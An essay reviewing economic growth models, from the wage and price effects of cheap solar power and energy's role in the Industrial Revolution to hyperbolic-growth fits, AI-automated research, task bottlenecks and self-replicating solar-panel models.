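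*The Economic Impacts of Clean Energy* (Arkolakis and Walsh, 2025) forecasts that wind and solar power will cut American wholesale power prices by 20 to 80 percent, depending largely on how sunny a place is, and raise real wages by 2 to 3 percent as a result. Brookings' *The economic impacts of clean power* dates the price fall to 2040, and Columbia Business School gives wage gains of up to 5 percent for the sunniest and windiest areas. That is a large gain from cheaper electricity, but it is a level effect, a one-time rise equal to perhaps a year or two of ordinary growth.

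Arkolakis and Walsh also expect clean energy to raise the growth rate, because it eases the drag from finite resources. Miners and drillers use up the best deposits first, while using sunlight doesn't deplete it. The effect may be small, though. If depletion made energy 2 percent harder to obtain each year and energy's share were 5 percent, the drag on annual growth would be 0.1 percentage points.

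### Energy in the Industrial Revolution

*The Role of Energy in the Industrial Revolution and Modern Economic Growth* (Stern and Kander, 2011) uses 200 years of Swedish data to offer a way to reconcile the small weight given to energy with the prominence of coal and steam engines in the history of the Industrial Revolution. Its measure of energy includes food, animal fodder and firewood as well as coal, oil and electricity. By that measure, the energy Swedes used was worth about 90 percent of GDP in 1800 and just over 10 percent in 2000.

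Their model adds energy to a standard growth model using the same kind of function as above, and they estimate σ at 0.64 to 0.69. In 1800 energy made up about half of gross output, which is GDP plus the value of the energy. At that share, even the lower elasticity of 0.5 implies that ten times the energy would have raised output by 82 percent before capital adjusted. Today, with energy's share at 5 percent, the same increase would raise output by less than 5 percent.

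Stern and Kander then simulated Swedish history with one factor at a time held at its starting level. If energy use had never risen above its 1800 level, GDP per person in 2000 would have been 42 percent of its actual level, because growth would have been about half a percentage point lower each year. Without the shift to better fuels such as electricity, it would have been 79 percent of its actual level, and without improvements in the technology for using energy, only 24 percent. Without any of these three changes, GDP per person would have fallen to a third of its 1800 level, because a population that roughly quadrupled would have shared the same effective supply of energy.

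Better technology for labour mattered about as much over the whole period. Without it, income in 2000 would have been 28 percent of its actual level. Nearly all of its contribution came in the second half of the twentieth century, when energy was no longer scarce.

The broad pattern is more convincing than any single figure. There are no capital or labour series for Sweden before 1850, so Stern and Kander had to calibrate the early decades, and their estimates show the technology for labour getting worse before 1900, which is hard to believe. Each rerun also leaves population and saving unchanged, though a poorer Sweden would surely have had fewer people.

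In their model, if the supply of energy and the technology for using it both stopped improving, output would settle into a steady state even if labour kept becoming more productive. Cheap solar power might then help the economy more by preventing scarce energy from limiting output again than by making growth faster.

### Do cost shares understate energy?

Some ecological economists think this approach starts from the wrong number. The physicist and economist Robert Ayres argued that growth depends on useful work, the part of energy that turns wheels, heats metal or drives current. *Turning point* (Ayres, 2006) describes a feedback loop in which more efficient engines and power stations make goods cheaper, people buy more of them, and larger factories reduce costs further. He reports that a model built on this idea reproduces the growth of the United States and Japan from 1900 to 1998 without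 the unexplained productivity term that standard models need.

Kümmel and Lindenberger (2014), in *How energy conversion drives economic growth far from the equilibrium*, estimated energy's weight directly from data for Germany, Japan and the United States. They found that it was much larger than energy's share of costs, while labour's weight was smaller than its share. Ayres, van den Bergh and colleagues (2013), in *The underestimated contribution of energy to economic growth*, argue that prices don't reflect what each input contributes because physical limits keep firms from freely swapping energy for labour or capital. If energy's true weight were 40 percent instead of 5, ten times the energy would multiply output by 2.5 before capital adjusted.

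The dispute therefore matters far more to the forecast than any choice between 5 and 10 percent. A good fit to past data can't settle the dispute, because energy use and output rose together for most of the twentieth century, and a regression can easily overstate energy's contribution to growth. The argument about physical limits can also support either side. If a factory can't use more power without more machines, cheaper power won't raise its output until someone pays for the machines.

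Fizaine and Court, in *Energy expenditure, economic growth, and the minimum EROI of society*, found that the American and world economies tended to grow slowly when energy spending was high relative to GDP, as in 1850–1945 and the 1970s. They tended to grow quickly when it was low or falling, as in 1945–1973. This fits Ayres's view, but it also fits a model in which scarce energy does harm and abundant energy helps modestly. Fast growth also lowers the ratio by itself, since GDP is the denominator.

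Ayres concluded from his theory that American growth was slowing and might soon cease, because energy had stopped getting cheaper and engines had stopped improving quickly. The American economy has instead grown by roughly 2 percent a year since then. Cheap solar power removes one of his premises, so someone who accepts his theory now has reason to expect faster growth.

### The case for abundance

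Advocates of energy abundance object that these calculations assume an economy structured roughly like today's. They argue that if energy were cheap enough, people would make fuel from air and water, irrigate deserts with desalinated seawater, and build bridges out of aluminium. The most optimistic advocates expect world economic growth to double to about 6 percent a year.

In effect, they assume that the elasticity of substitution rises above 1 when energy becomes very cheap. With σ = 2 and a 5 percent energy share, ten times as much energy would raise output by 23 percent, and a thousand times as much would multiply it by 6.4. Energy alone could then sustain 6 percent growth for about 32 years, but energy use would have to rise by about 24 percent a year throughout.

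Present evidence doesn't seem to support the idea that new uses of cheap energy will keep raising output. Many proposed uses replace something people already buy. Synthetic petrol, for example, is worth no more to a driver than ordinary petrol. But new uses for a cheap input are hard to predict, and estimates based on decades of expensive energy would probably miss them.

In *Answering the techno-pessimists part 2*, Noah Smith argues that solar power had no visible effect on productivity by 2019 because it supplied only about 3 percent of electricity and was barely cheaper than coal or gas. Replacing a coal plant with a solar plant at 97 percent of the price saves almost nothing, but power at a half or a third of the price would make a big difference. He also blames much of the productivity slowdown of the 1970s on expensive oil, and suggests that innovation in physical things may do more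 for growth than innovation in software, though he says he can't prove it.

He is surely right about price and scale, but the size of the boom is more doubtful. Halving the cost of all American electricity would save about 1 percent of GDP. Spread over ten years, that adds 0.1 percentage points a year to growth, before counting any new uses firms find for the power. The oil shocks of the 1970s also give his case little support, since Baqaee and Farhi's larger estimate of their effect is still only 0.61 percent of world output.

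### Hanson's two growth modes

Cheap energy could still speed up growth if it made investment far more rewarding. The economist Robin Hanson worked out how much more rewarding investment would have to be (Hanson (1998), in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*). The answer follows from three of the equations in his model:

r = p + a g (the return savers demand)

r = i A (the part of a project's return that the investor keeps)

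g + n = s A (total growth)

The savers' return r depends on their impatience p, on their aversion to risk a, and on the growth of consumption per person g, because people who expect to be richer later need more persuading to save now. A is the total return on the worst project that anyone funds, i is the fraction of it that goes to the investor and not to imitators or the public, n is population growth, and s is the fraction of all capital, skills included, that goes into making more capital. Combining the equations gives

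A = (p − a n) / (i − a s)

With Hanson's values for 1995 (p = 3 percent, a = 1, n = 1.4 percent, i = 0.5 and s = 0.34), A is 10 percent and consumption per person grows by 2 percent a year. In this slow mode, impatience holds returns down, and better technology mostly leads people to save more. As s approaches i, the denominator shrinks towards zero and the economy enters the fast mode, in which growth can rise steeply. At s = 0.45, growth per person is 13 percent a year, but the worst project must then return 32 percent.

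The worst project matters because investors compete. Nobody owns the right to invent a new kind of car or film, so investors rush into a promising idea as soon as it looks barely profitable, and lose the extra return they might have earned by waiting. A technology that greatly improves only some projects may therefore do nothing for growth. To raise growth, it has to improve almost all projects, including the worst, and most need land, skilled people, permits and customers as well as energy.

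Hanson expected almost-free electricity to have only a minor effect, at least in the short term, because most of what customers pay is for transporting power. Panels on a factory's own roof avoid some of that cost. Even so, in either of the earlier calculations with a 5 percent share (ten times the energy with an elasticity of 1, or unlimited energy with an elasticity of 0.5), the return on the worst project would rise from 10 percent to just under 12. Hanson's model has no diminishing returns to capital in general, so the benefit would last, but cheap solar power alone would raise growth per person only from 2 percent to about 2.9, far short of the fast mode.

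Hanson thought that all new technologies together might bring s/i close to the required 100 percent by about 2150. His estimate of the ratio rose from 13 percent in 1750 to 68 percent in 1995. The same formula gives roughly 60 percent for 2025, when world output grew at 3.1 percent and population at about 0.9 percent. A single year is weak evidence against the trend. But the trend was not independent evidence that growth would speed up either, because Hanson inferred the ratio from growth rates.

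A technology would pass his test only if it relieved the shortage of labour and skill in nearly every project at once. Solar-powered machines that could do most human work might do this.

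## Feedback models: technology that speeds up its own growth

For most of history, better crops and tools fed more people, who supplied more labour and came up with further improvements. Researchers who expect growth to speed up see this feedback loop as the main force in economic history. In their view, it stalled when higher incomes stopped leading to larger families, and machines that can do research and ordinary work could restart it. Solar power matters in this account mainly as a source of energy for those machines.

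### More people, more ideas

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer turned the loop into a growth model. In its simplest form, technology, A, determines how many people the land can feed. Whenever incomes rise above subsistence, people have more children until incomes fall back, so population, N, keeps pace with technology:

N = cA

Each person also has the same small chance of inventing something useful, and everyone else can copy the invention for nothing. Twice as many people therefore produce twice as many ideas, and each idea helps all of them. The growth rate of technology is then proportional to population:

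(dA/dt)/A = gN

Since N is proportional to A, the two grow at the same percentage rate, which gives

dN/dt = gN²

This is the growth equation with a feedback exponent of 1 and no ceiling. Its solution is the hyperbola N(t) = C/(t* − t), where C = 1/g and t* is the time of the singularity. The percentage growth rate is 1/(t* − t), so a population grows by 1 percent a year 100 years before the singularity and by 2 percent a year 50 years before it. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before.

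Kremer also looked for evidence in regions that had lost contact with one another. When the ice sheets melted, rising seas cut off the Americas, Australia and Tasmania from the Old World. If more people produce more ideas, the larger regions should have developed faster, and they did. By 1500, Eurasia and Africa were the most technologically advanced, followed by the Americas, Australia and then Tasmania. But these are only a few cases, and the regions also differed in climate, crops and the animals available for farming. Inventions have also clustered in particular places and periods, such as Song China and England during the Industrial Revolution, while large populations elsewhere invented much less.

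### Fitting the curve to history

In 1960, before Kremer explained the hyperbola, the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted one to estimates of world population from the year 1 to 1958. They found that it became infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. With C rounded to 200 billion, their curve correctly gives 2 billion people in 1927, 3 billion in 1960 and 5 billion in 1987. For the start of 2026, which has now passed, it gives about 230 billion, but the world has a little over 8 billion people.

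Andrey Korotayev, who models long-run social change, built a similar model of world output. If output grows in proportion to output times population, and population is proportional to the square root of output, then growth is proportional to output to the power of 1.5, a feedback exponent of 0.5. His curve becomes infinite in 2005. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto, 2025) notes that this date looks strikingly close to the financial crisis of 2008, but attributes the match to coincidence.

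In *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, the geophysicists Johansen and Sornette (2001) dated the singularity to 2052, plus or minus 10 years. A plain hyperbolic curve fitted to population gave them 2078. They then added waves that become more frequent as the singularity approaches, which improved the fit and gave 2056, with a second solution at 2079. They got the margin by repeating the calculation on eight versions of the population data, one of which they set aside because it disagreed with the others. The two solutions are 23 years apart, which is more than the 20-year range the margin covers.

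They also fitted the Dow Jones share index from 1790 onwards, and the fit gave a singularity in 2053. They predicted that the index would reach 36,000 to 40,000 in 2018–2020. It first closed above 36,000 in November 2021 and above 40,000 in May 2024, so the forecast was only a few years early. But many steady growth rates would have given an equally accurate forecast.

In 2020, David Roodman, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, added random shocks to the equation for world output. Shocks such as plagues, wars and lucky inventions can push growth off its path, so the model gives a range of futures instead of a single date when output becomes infinite. In half of those futures, this happens by 2047.

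| Data | Year in which the fitted curve becomes infinite |
|---|---|
| World population, 1–1958 | 2026 |
| World output, Korotayev's fit | 2005 |
| World population, 0–1998, plain curve | 2078 |
| World population, 0–1998, with waves | 2056 or 2079 |
| Dow Jones index from 1790, plain curve | 2068 |
| Dow Jones index from 1790, with waves | 2053 |
| World output with random shocks, Roodman's fit | 2047 (median) |

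These fits are good evidence that growth sped up over the last two thousand years, since an exponential curve fits the same data badly. But any date they give for the singularity is unreliable, because it depends heavily on the most recent data. At an exponent of 1, raising the estimate of current growth from 1 percent to 1.25 percent moves the singularity from 100 years away to 80. According to Bellina and colleagues, Charlemagne, using the data available in 800, would have predicted a singularity within 300 years, while Napoleon, a thousand years later, would have predicted one within 30.

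They also object that the equations contain nothing that could slow growth, so the fitted date gives no information about when growth will slow. They add that the singularity appears only when the equation treats time and population as continuous, while real populations change in whole steps, one birth at a time.

The objection about whole steps is correct, but counting in steps only delays the explosive growth by a few years. Suppose x starts at 1 and at first grows by 2 percent a year, with an exponent of 1. In the continuous equation, x becomes infinite in year 50. If x changes only once a year, it always remains finite, but it is 18 times its starting size in year 50 and a million times by year 57.

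### Why population left the curve

Population growth peaked at about 2.1 percent a year around 1970 and has since fallen to about 0.9 percent. World population took 123 years to grow from 1 billion to 2 billion and 47 years to grow from 2 billion to 4 billion. If growth had stayed hyperbolic, the next doubling would have taken about 25 years, but it took 48, ending in 2022.

The usual explanation is that higher incomes, which had once raised births, began to lower them. As people became richer, more of their children survived, schooling made each child more expensive, women had better-paid alternatives to staying at home, and contraception became widely available, so families chose to have fewer children. Kremer allowed for this in a fuller version of his model, in which rising income speeds up population growth in poor societies and slows it in rich ones.

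This slowdown in population growth was a kind of saturation, but it doesn't fit a logistic model in which a population runs out of food, because birth rates fell first in countries where food was becoming more plentiful. Economic growth continued, since people kept inventing things and the gains now went into higher incomes instead of larger populations.

Johansen and Sornette interpret the slowdown differently. Real systems round off a mathematical singularity as they approach it, so the two researchers take the 1970 peak in growth as a sign that humanity has already entered the transition. The peak came some 80 years before their date for the singularity, a gap of only 4 percent of the period they studied. Their interpretation is hard to test, because either faster or slower growth would support the singularity. The explanation from family size at least predicts which countries should slow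 down first.

Invention might also speed up without population growth, if new technologies are combinations of old ones. Ten components can form 1,023 combinations, and twenty can form over a million. If a fixed fraction of the possible combinations became new components each year, the number of components would reach infinity in a finite time. Bellina and colleagues show that versions of this model reproduce the hyperbolic curves for population and output, depending on which combinations count. Counting only pairs gives Kremer's N². But their data on American patents show that combination need not lead to a singularity. The number of technology codes, the categories that describe what an invention contains, rose roughly linearly until 1980. Patents, which combine those codes, grew exponentially.

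### Machines that design better machines

Computers could restore the broken link, because a richer economy can build more of them. In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity could design even better machines, since designing machines is itself an intellectual activity.

Kendiukhov (2020), in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, gives about the simplest version. While humans do the engineering, AI of level A improves at a rate set by human intelligence, I, which stays constant:

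dA/dt = kIA

This is exponential growth. Once A passes I, the AI takes over as engineer, A replaces I, and the equation becomes

dA/dt = kA²

The feedback exponent has jumped from 0 to 1. In Kendiukhov's example, AI starts at a hundredth of the human level and doubles every 18 months. It matches humans after 10 years and reaches infinity about two years later. Starting at a thousandth of the human level would add only five years.

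The result depends almost entirely on the assumption that an engineer twice as intelligent makes progress twice as fast, in percentage terms, however advanced the technology already is. Kendiukhov shows how much this assumption matters by letting the growth rate rise with the logarithm of A instead. Growth then still speeds up, but never reaches infinity in finite time. The example also measures intelligence by processor speed, which is a convenient but weak guide to research ability.

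Economists use a research equation with an extra term, because past discoveries can make new ones harder to find:

growth rate of A = constant × R^λ / A^β

R is the amount of research effort. The exponent λ measures how much adding effort helps, and is below 1 if researchers get in one another's way. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. A grows at a steady rate only if R grows β/λ times as fast as A.

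The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated λ/β at about one-third for the American economy. They found that research productivity halves every 13 years, so the country has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growth steady. It has done this by putting more people into research, which can't continue indefinitely if the population stops growing.

### Automating research and automating production

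*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), a review of the economic models, finds surprisingly different results depending on whether AI automates research while people still do the ordinary work, or automates the ordinary work and leaves technological progress as it was.

If machines do the research, R grows with the stock of capital, which grows with output. Output is roughly technology times labour, so R rises in proportion to A. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β), and growth becomes hyperbolic only if λ is greater than β. Bloom's ratio of λ to β is one-third, so growth does not become hyperbolic. Automated research would still raise the long-run growth rate of technology from one-third of the rate of population growth to one-half. At today's population growth of 0.9 percent a year, that is a rise from 0.3 to 0.45 percent a year.

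There would probably be a large surge first. Trammell and Korinek calculate that if AI software were as capable and efficient as the brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. That capacity had been doubling about every ten months.

The ratio may be much higher in the fields that matter most for AI. In computer chips, efficiency has grown about five times as fast as the research workforce, which suggests a ratio of about 5. For AI software, the estimate is above 1. Bloom's average may also be too low, because the typical researcher becomes less talented as the profession expands, whereas AI companies could copy their best system. One correction for this raises the average to three-fifths. An automated laboratory might therefore improve its own chips and software explosively even if progress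 in the rest of the economy was not explosive.

Other parts of research could still hold growth back. Some experiments have to happen one after another, and adding researchers doesn't shorten a year-long trial. AI may need data from real work, which accumulates only as fast as people and firms do the work. Companies may also spend less on research if they expect rivals to make each invention obsolete within weeks.

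Automating production works through machines that build machines. If a machine can do everything a worker can, output is

Y = AK + BL

where A is now the output of each machine and B the output of each worker. Doubling the machines doubles their output, so the shortage of workers no longer causes diminishing returns. If machines produce half their own value each year, their owners reinvest 40 percent of that, and a tenth of the machines wear out, the stock grows by 10 percent a year. The rate is constant as long as A is constant, and rises if machines improve. Automating production alone therefore gives fast growth more reliably than automating research alone, but it needs better machines to make the growth rate keep rising.

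When AI does both, the two loops reinforce each other. Suppose output is A × K^α, where α is the percentage rise in output from a 1 percent rise in capital. Better technology raises output, some of the output becomes capital, and capital pays for research. Growth is hyperbolic if

λ/(1 − α) > β, or equivalently α > 1 − λ/β

With Bloom's ratio, α has to exceed about two-thirds. It is roughly one-third today because most work needs people, and it would be close to 1 if machines could do all the work.

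The economy has many kinds of research, and progress in one helps others. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) gives a condition for explosive growth in a network of research sectors. Growth becomes explosive, meaning its rate keeps rising, if the technological loops between sectors and the economic loop from output back to research are together strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

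Links between fields can make growth accelerate. Suppose that in both chips and software, each 1 percent of progress makes further progress 1 percent harder, but also speeds up research by 0.6 percent in the same field and 0.5 percent in the other. Neither field can sustain acceleration alone, because the 0.6 percent speedup is smaller than the 1 percent increase in difficulty. When both advance by 1 percent, research in each speeds up by 1.1 percent, which outweighs the added difficulty, so growth accelerates.

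In a simple simulation calibrated to recent trends in AI, fully automating software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. In *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?*, Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, gives rough odds for each feedback loop working by itself: about 50 percent for software, 65 percent for better chip designs and 80 percent for producing more chips. These are judgements, but their order makes sense, since producing more chips adds research capacity even when new ideas are scarce, although it also takes factories, materials and power.

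By late 2026, AI writes most of the code at the leading AI companies and does a growing share of their research. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues note in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* that Anthropic and OpenAI have said they plan to use their models to develop the next ones. But the simulation starts with AI doing all software research, which has not happened yet, and most research in other fields still depends on people and laboratories. The feedback loop exists, but nobody has yet shown that it is strong enough to keep accelerating.

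### Weak links

A factory that automates 99 of its 100 tasks still has to wait for the last one. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, build a model of the whole economy around this problem. They treat tasks as complements, with an elasticity of substitution σ of 0.3. If tasks that account for a share s of costs become infinitely productive, output rises by a factor of

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

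The same arithmetic limited the gain from unlimited energy to about 5 percent. Software makes up about 2 percent of American output, so making it infinitely productive would add at most 2 percent unless σ were above one-half. Infinite productivity in all work done at a computer, about a third of the economy, would raise output by less than 20 percent. If σ were 0.5, the gain would instead be 50 percent, and if it were 0.75, output would more than triple.

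Those calculations freeze everything else. Jones and Tonetti also simulate an economy in which automation produces ideas and ideas lead to more automation. They measure the strength of the loop by a number Φ:

Φ = λ/β × [θ_L + θ_K × s/(1 − s)]

Here θ_L and θ_K measure how much new ideas improve workers and machines, and s is the long-run share of income that goes to capital, about 0.36. If Φ is below 1, growth settles at a steady rate of Φn/(1 − Φ), where n is population growth, but if Φ is above 1, growth explodes.

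If machines keep improving as they have across American business since 1950, Φ in the model is 0.95. Growth in income per person rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and people in 2060 are 13 percent richer than without any acceleration. If machines everywhere improve as fast as those in the computer industry, Φ is 2.06. Growth passes 6 percent in 2030 and approaches 10 percent in 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need a person, in which case growth eventually slows to the rate at which people improve at those tasks.

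The business-as-usual simulation is less reassuring for sceptics than it looks. With Φ at 0.95 and population growing by 1 percent a year, growth eventually settles at 19 percent a year, though this takes centuries. That figure is very sensitive to Φ, which depends on how fast people have handed over tasks to machines. Jones and Tonetti measured this pace by asking ChatGPT to list the tasks in an industry and judge when each became automated. By its estimates, the share of tasks that people still do fell from 67 percent in 1950 to 19 percent in 2023, or by about 1.7 percent a year. By their rough formula, halving that pace would reduce Φ to below 0.6 and long-run growth to a little over 1 percent a year.

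The fast simulation starts in 2020 with growth of 4.2 percent, about twice the actual rate, so the economy has already fallen behind the simulated path.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers to weak links. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives the example of a computer that can invert a matrix almost instantly, while a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. Growth speeds up only after machines have taken over the vast majority of such steps.

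Critics mostly accept the logic but dispute the pace. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040, because it expects automation to come sooner than Jones and Tonetti do. Davidson and colleagues likewise find that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if machines take over tasks fast enough.

The model shows how fast that would have to be. While the split of income between capital and labour holds steady, income per person grows by

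0.5 percent + 1.43 × the yearly fall in the share of tasks that people do

For 30 percent growth, that share would have to shrink by about a fifth every year, compared with 1.7 percent in the past. Starting at 19 percent, it would fall to about 1 percent after 14 years. AI that could do any office job might shrink the share that fast for a while by taking over office tasks, but automating the rest would require robots in kitchens, on building sites and in hospitals. Growth theory can't settle whether this will happen, because it depends on progress in robotics and on how quickly firms reorganise.

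### Is explosive growth a knife edge?

The policy analyst Samuel Hammond makes a more general objection in the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023). In the simplest growth model with machines that build machines, the outcome depends on α. If α is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If it is slightly lower, diminishing returns bring growth to a halt unless technology improves, and if it is slightly higher, growth accelerates without limit. Hammond argues that this model is too fragile to support a forecast of 30 percent annual growth.

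Exponential growth is fragile because it needs α to equal exactly 1, but explosive growth only needs α to exceed a threshold. Once machines also do research, that threshold is well below 1. Hammond himself quotes a calculation that puts it at 0.68, which is 1 minus Bloom's ratio of about 0.32. If full automation raises α to 0.9 or 0.95, α will be well above the threshold.

Hammond argues more convincingly that the ratio may not stay at 0.32. He expects it to fall towards zero as researchers exhaust the easier discoveries, unless there is a major breakthrough. If it fell to 0.05, α would have to exceed 0.95, and natural resources alone could keep α below that. Bloom's data come from decades in which research effort grew by a few percent a year, so they may be a poor guide to an economy that multiplies its research a thousandfold.

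He also doubts that increasing returns in one industry add up to increasing returns overall. A pizzeria that reinvests its profits in better ovens can grow faster and faster until its customers have had enough pizza and spend their money on hamburgers, which the pizza ovens don't help to make. This is a good argument against generalising from one product, but it is weaker when the product is research ability, which helps to make pizza, hamburgers and ovens. Whether AI is specialised like a pizza oven or works as a general-purpose researcher is an empirical question, though recent AI looks much less specialised than an oven.

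Hammond thinks the history of productivity fits a straight line better than an exponential, which in the growth equation means an exponent of −1. He cites the economist Thomas Philippon, who found that the slope of American productivity changed only once in 130 years, around 1930, after electricity had spread through industry. Hammond expects AI to make the line steeper in the same way, perhaps dramatically, after which the percentage growth rate would fall again. That would be a lasting gain without an explosion. But the British record, which goes back further, bends upwards twice between 1600 and 1914, and a line that keeps bending upwards is hard to distinguish from a slowly accelerating curve.

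### Nordhaus's tests

The economist William Nordhaus proposed looking for early signs of a singularity in the data. If computers were becoming good substitutes for everything else, productivity growth should be speeding up, information technology should be taking a growing share of investment, and capital's share of income should be rising towards 100 percent. Kendiukhov summarizes the 2015 tests as tending to show that a singularity was not near.

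Newer figures for the capital share support the same conclusion. According to Jones and Tonetti, the capital share in American private business was 35 percent in 1950, 33 percent in 2000 and 42 percent in 2023. At the 2000–2023 pace, it would take about 150 years to reach 100 percent.

Tests of this kind are good at ruling out an explosion that has already begun, but they are much weaker as forecasts. In Jones and Tonetti's slower simulation, a future in which people always keep some tasks and a future that ends in an explosion are indistinguishable for 75 years, and growth can accelerate for decades while the capital share hardly moves. A sudden advance in AI would also not show up in data from before it happened. But world output is still growing at an ordinary pace, and the tests put the burden of proof on anyone who claims that the acceleration is already visible in the economy.

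### Equations without energy

Kremer's equation contains people and technology, Kendiukhov's contains only intelligence, and Jones and Tonetti's model contains capital, labour, tasks and ideas. None of them has a term for energy, although every machine in them would need power.

These models therefore can't show that cheap solar power causes explosive growth. In them, cheaper electricity gives the economy a one-off gain at most. That gain makes explosive growth start sooner if it was going to happen anyway, but it can't produce explosive growth in a model with diminishing returns.

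The models also cannot show whether a lack of energy would stop the growth they predict. If output grew by 30 percent each year while energy use per unit of output fell by 2 percent each year, energy use would reach a thousand times its present level in under 30 years. The equations would still predict growth beyond that point.

Trammell and Korinek come closest to filling the gap. They add a resource in fixed supply, which they call land, and give it 5 percent of income. Even with machines doing all the work, growth in output then settles at

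technology growth / 0.05

or 20 times the rate of technology growth, compared with about 1.5 times today. If technology improves by 1 percent a year, output grows by 20 percent a year. That is explosive by present standards, but at a constant rate, whereas without the fixed resource the same machines would make growth accelerate. With a resource share of 10 percent, growth would be 10 percent a year.

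If the resource were also hard to replace, with an elasticity of substitution below 1, it would eventually stop growth. Trammell and Korinek don't expect this soon, because so much sunlight is still unused.

How a model treats energy therefore matters a lot. Oil in the ground behaves like land, because nobody can manufacture more of it. Sunlight is also fixed, but for now the number of panels limits the supply of solar power. Panels are manufactured, so they belong with the machines in these equations, at least until the good sites run out.

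## Solar panels that help make more solar panels

Solar factories use a lot of energy to purify silicon, melt glass and smelt aluminium, and the panels they make can supply it. Coal mines and oil wells also use some of the energy they produce, but a solar factory has no deposit to run down. If panels could power the production of ever more panels, energy supply might keep growing until the good sites ran out. How far this loop can go depends mostly on what else panel-making needs, above all workers and machines.

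### The price loop

Suppose a better design halves the cost of making panels, and the price of power also halves. Panel factories then pay half as much for energy, so panels get cheaper again, and so does power. Carl Shulman works through this loop on Reflective Disequilibrium, assuming that energy makes up 20 percent of the cost of new panels, which he took to be about right in 2020.

Let c be the new cost of a panel and p the new price of power, both as fractions of their old levels. Then

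c = 0.5 × (0.8 + 0.2p)

The better design alone lowers c to 0.5. Once power costs half as much, c falls to 0.45, a further cut of 10 percent. That makes power cheaper again, and c falls to 0.445, a further cut of about 1 percent. Each saving is a tenth of the one before:

0.5 − 0.05 − 0.005 − 0.0005 − … = 0.444

In Shulman's example, the loop turns a price cut of 50 percent into one of 56 percent and then stops. If energy made up 80 percent of the cost, the same design would lower the price to a sixth of its old level, but still only once. The loop also weakens as it runs, because energy gets cheaper while the other inputs don't. By the end of the example, energy accounts for only 10 percent of the cost of a panel. The real effect on prices is probably smaller, since panels are only part of the cost of solar power.

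Shulman points out that a panel takes several times longer to earn back its price than to generate the energy used to make it, because wages and equipment make up most of its price. He expects the loop to stay weak unless automation cuts those costs or people want much more energy for unrelated reasons.

### Lemoine's four kinds of energy

The price loop describes how cheaper energy affects the cost of a panel, but not how growing numbers of panels affect the economy. *Climbing the Energy Ladder* (Lemoine, 2025) adds energy to a standard growth model and finds that the long-run result depends on how people obtain that energy.

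A *harvested* resource, such as wood, comes from a fixed amount of land, so a growing population lowers output per person. A *mined* resource, such as coal, needs workers and machines for as long as the mine produces, and adding more of both lets energy keep pace with population. A *tapped* resource, such as oil, needs most of its inputs when a crew drills the well, after which pressure pushes the oil out, and output per person can shrink if each well yields too little. A *manufactured* resource, such as solar panels, also delivers energy for years after one investment, but it comes from a factory, so making more doesn't require finding new deposits. In the model, only a manufactured resource can drive lasting growth by itself.

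In the May 2025 version of the paper, Lemoine also argued that coal and oil may have been necessary steps towards solar power. Developing solar panels takes expensive research, which a society living on wood might never be able to afford. Coal could make that society rich enough to develop oil, and oil could then make it rich enough to develop panels. The December 2025 version keeps the results on solar power and robots but drops this argument. It also adds an unfinished numerical study of climate policy.

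The solar part of the model has two main equations:

dR/dt = F(L, K, E_R) − wR

E = QR

R is the number of panels, and w is the fraction that wears out each year. F is the number of new panels that factories make from labour L, capital K and energy E_R. Each panel yields Q units of energy a year, and together the panels supply E. The panel factories use E_R of this energy, and the rest of the economy uses what is left.

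F is a production function with an adjustable elasticity of substitution, σ:

F = [(1 − κ) X^φ + κ (A E_R)^φ]^(1/φ), where φ = (σ − 1)/σ

X is a bundle of labour and capital, κ is the weight on energy, and A measures how well factories turn energy into panels. Here σ measures how easily energy can replace workers and machines in the panel factory only.

The outcome depends on the product P = A × Q, which combines how well energy makes panels with how well panels make energy. Lemoine derives a threshold for it:

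P* = (w + n) × [(w + ρ) / (κ(w + n))]^(σ/(σ − 1))

Here n is population growth and ρ is the rate at which people discount the future. With his values (w = 0.5 percent, n = 1 percent, ρ = 1.52 percent and κ = 0.5), P* is 0.0056 if σ is 0.5 and 0.109 if σ is 2. He also sets all technical progress to zero to isolate the effect of energy.

### Shrinking, constant or growing output

Keeping output per person constant takes a certain share of all energy, which has to go back into the panel factories. Lemoine's equations imply that this share is

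(P/P*)^(σ − 1)

| Panel productivity | Share needed if σ = 0.5 | Outcome | Share needed if σ = 2 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the threshold | 200% | Output per person shrinks | 25% | Constant |
| Half the threshold | 141% | Output per person shrinks | 50% | Constant |
| Twice the threshold | 71% | Constant | 200% | Lasting growth |
| Four times the threshold | 50% | Constant | 400% | Lasting growth |

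No economy can put more than 100 percent of its energy into panels, so output cannot stay constant at any higher figure. What happens instead depends on σ.

If σ is below 1, energy and the other inputs are complements, so factories can't do without energy. If panels yield too little energy, the factories would need more than the whole economy has. Energy per person then dwindles, and output per person falls with it.

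If σ is above 1, better panels make energy a better bargain than labour, and factories switch to it. Beyond the threshold, workers and machines drop out of panel-making altogether and energy alone makes panels. The energy supply then follows

dE/dt = (ms − w)E

where s is the share of energy that goes back into panels and m = P × κ^(σ/(σ − 1)) is the yearly energy gained from each unit invested. Nothing in the brackets depends on the size of E, so the supply can grow at a constant rate for as long as there is room for more panels.

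If σ is exactly 1, there is no threshold. With Lemoine's values, the factories use 37 percent of all energy however good the panels are, and output per person stays constant in the long run. Better panels raise output per person once, to a new constant level.

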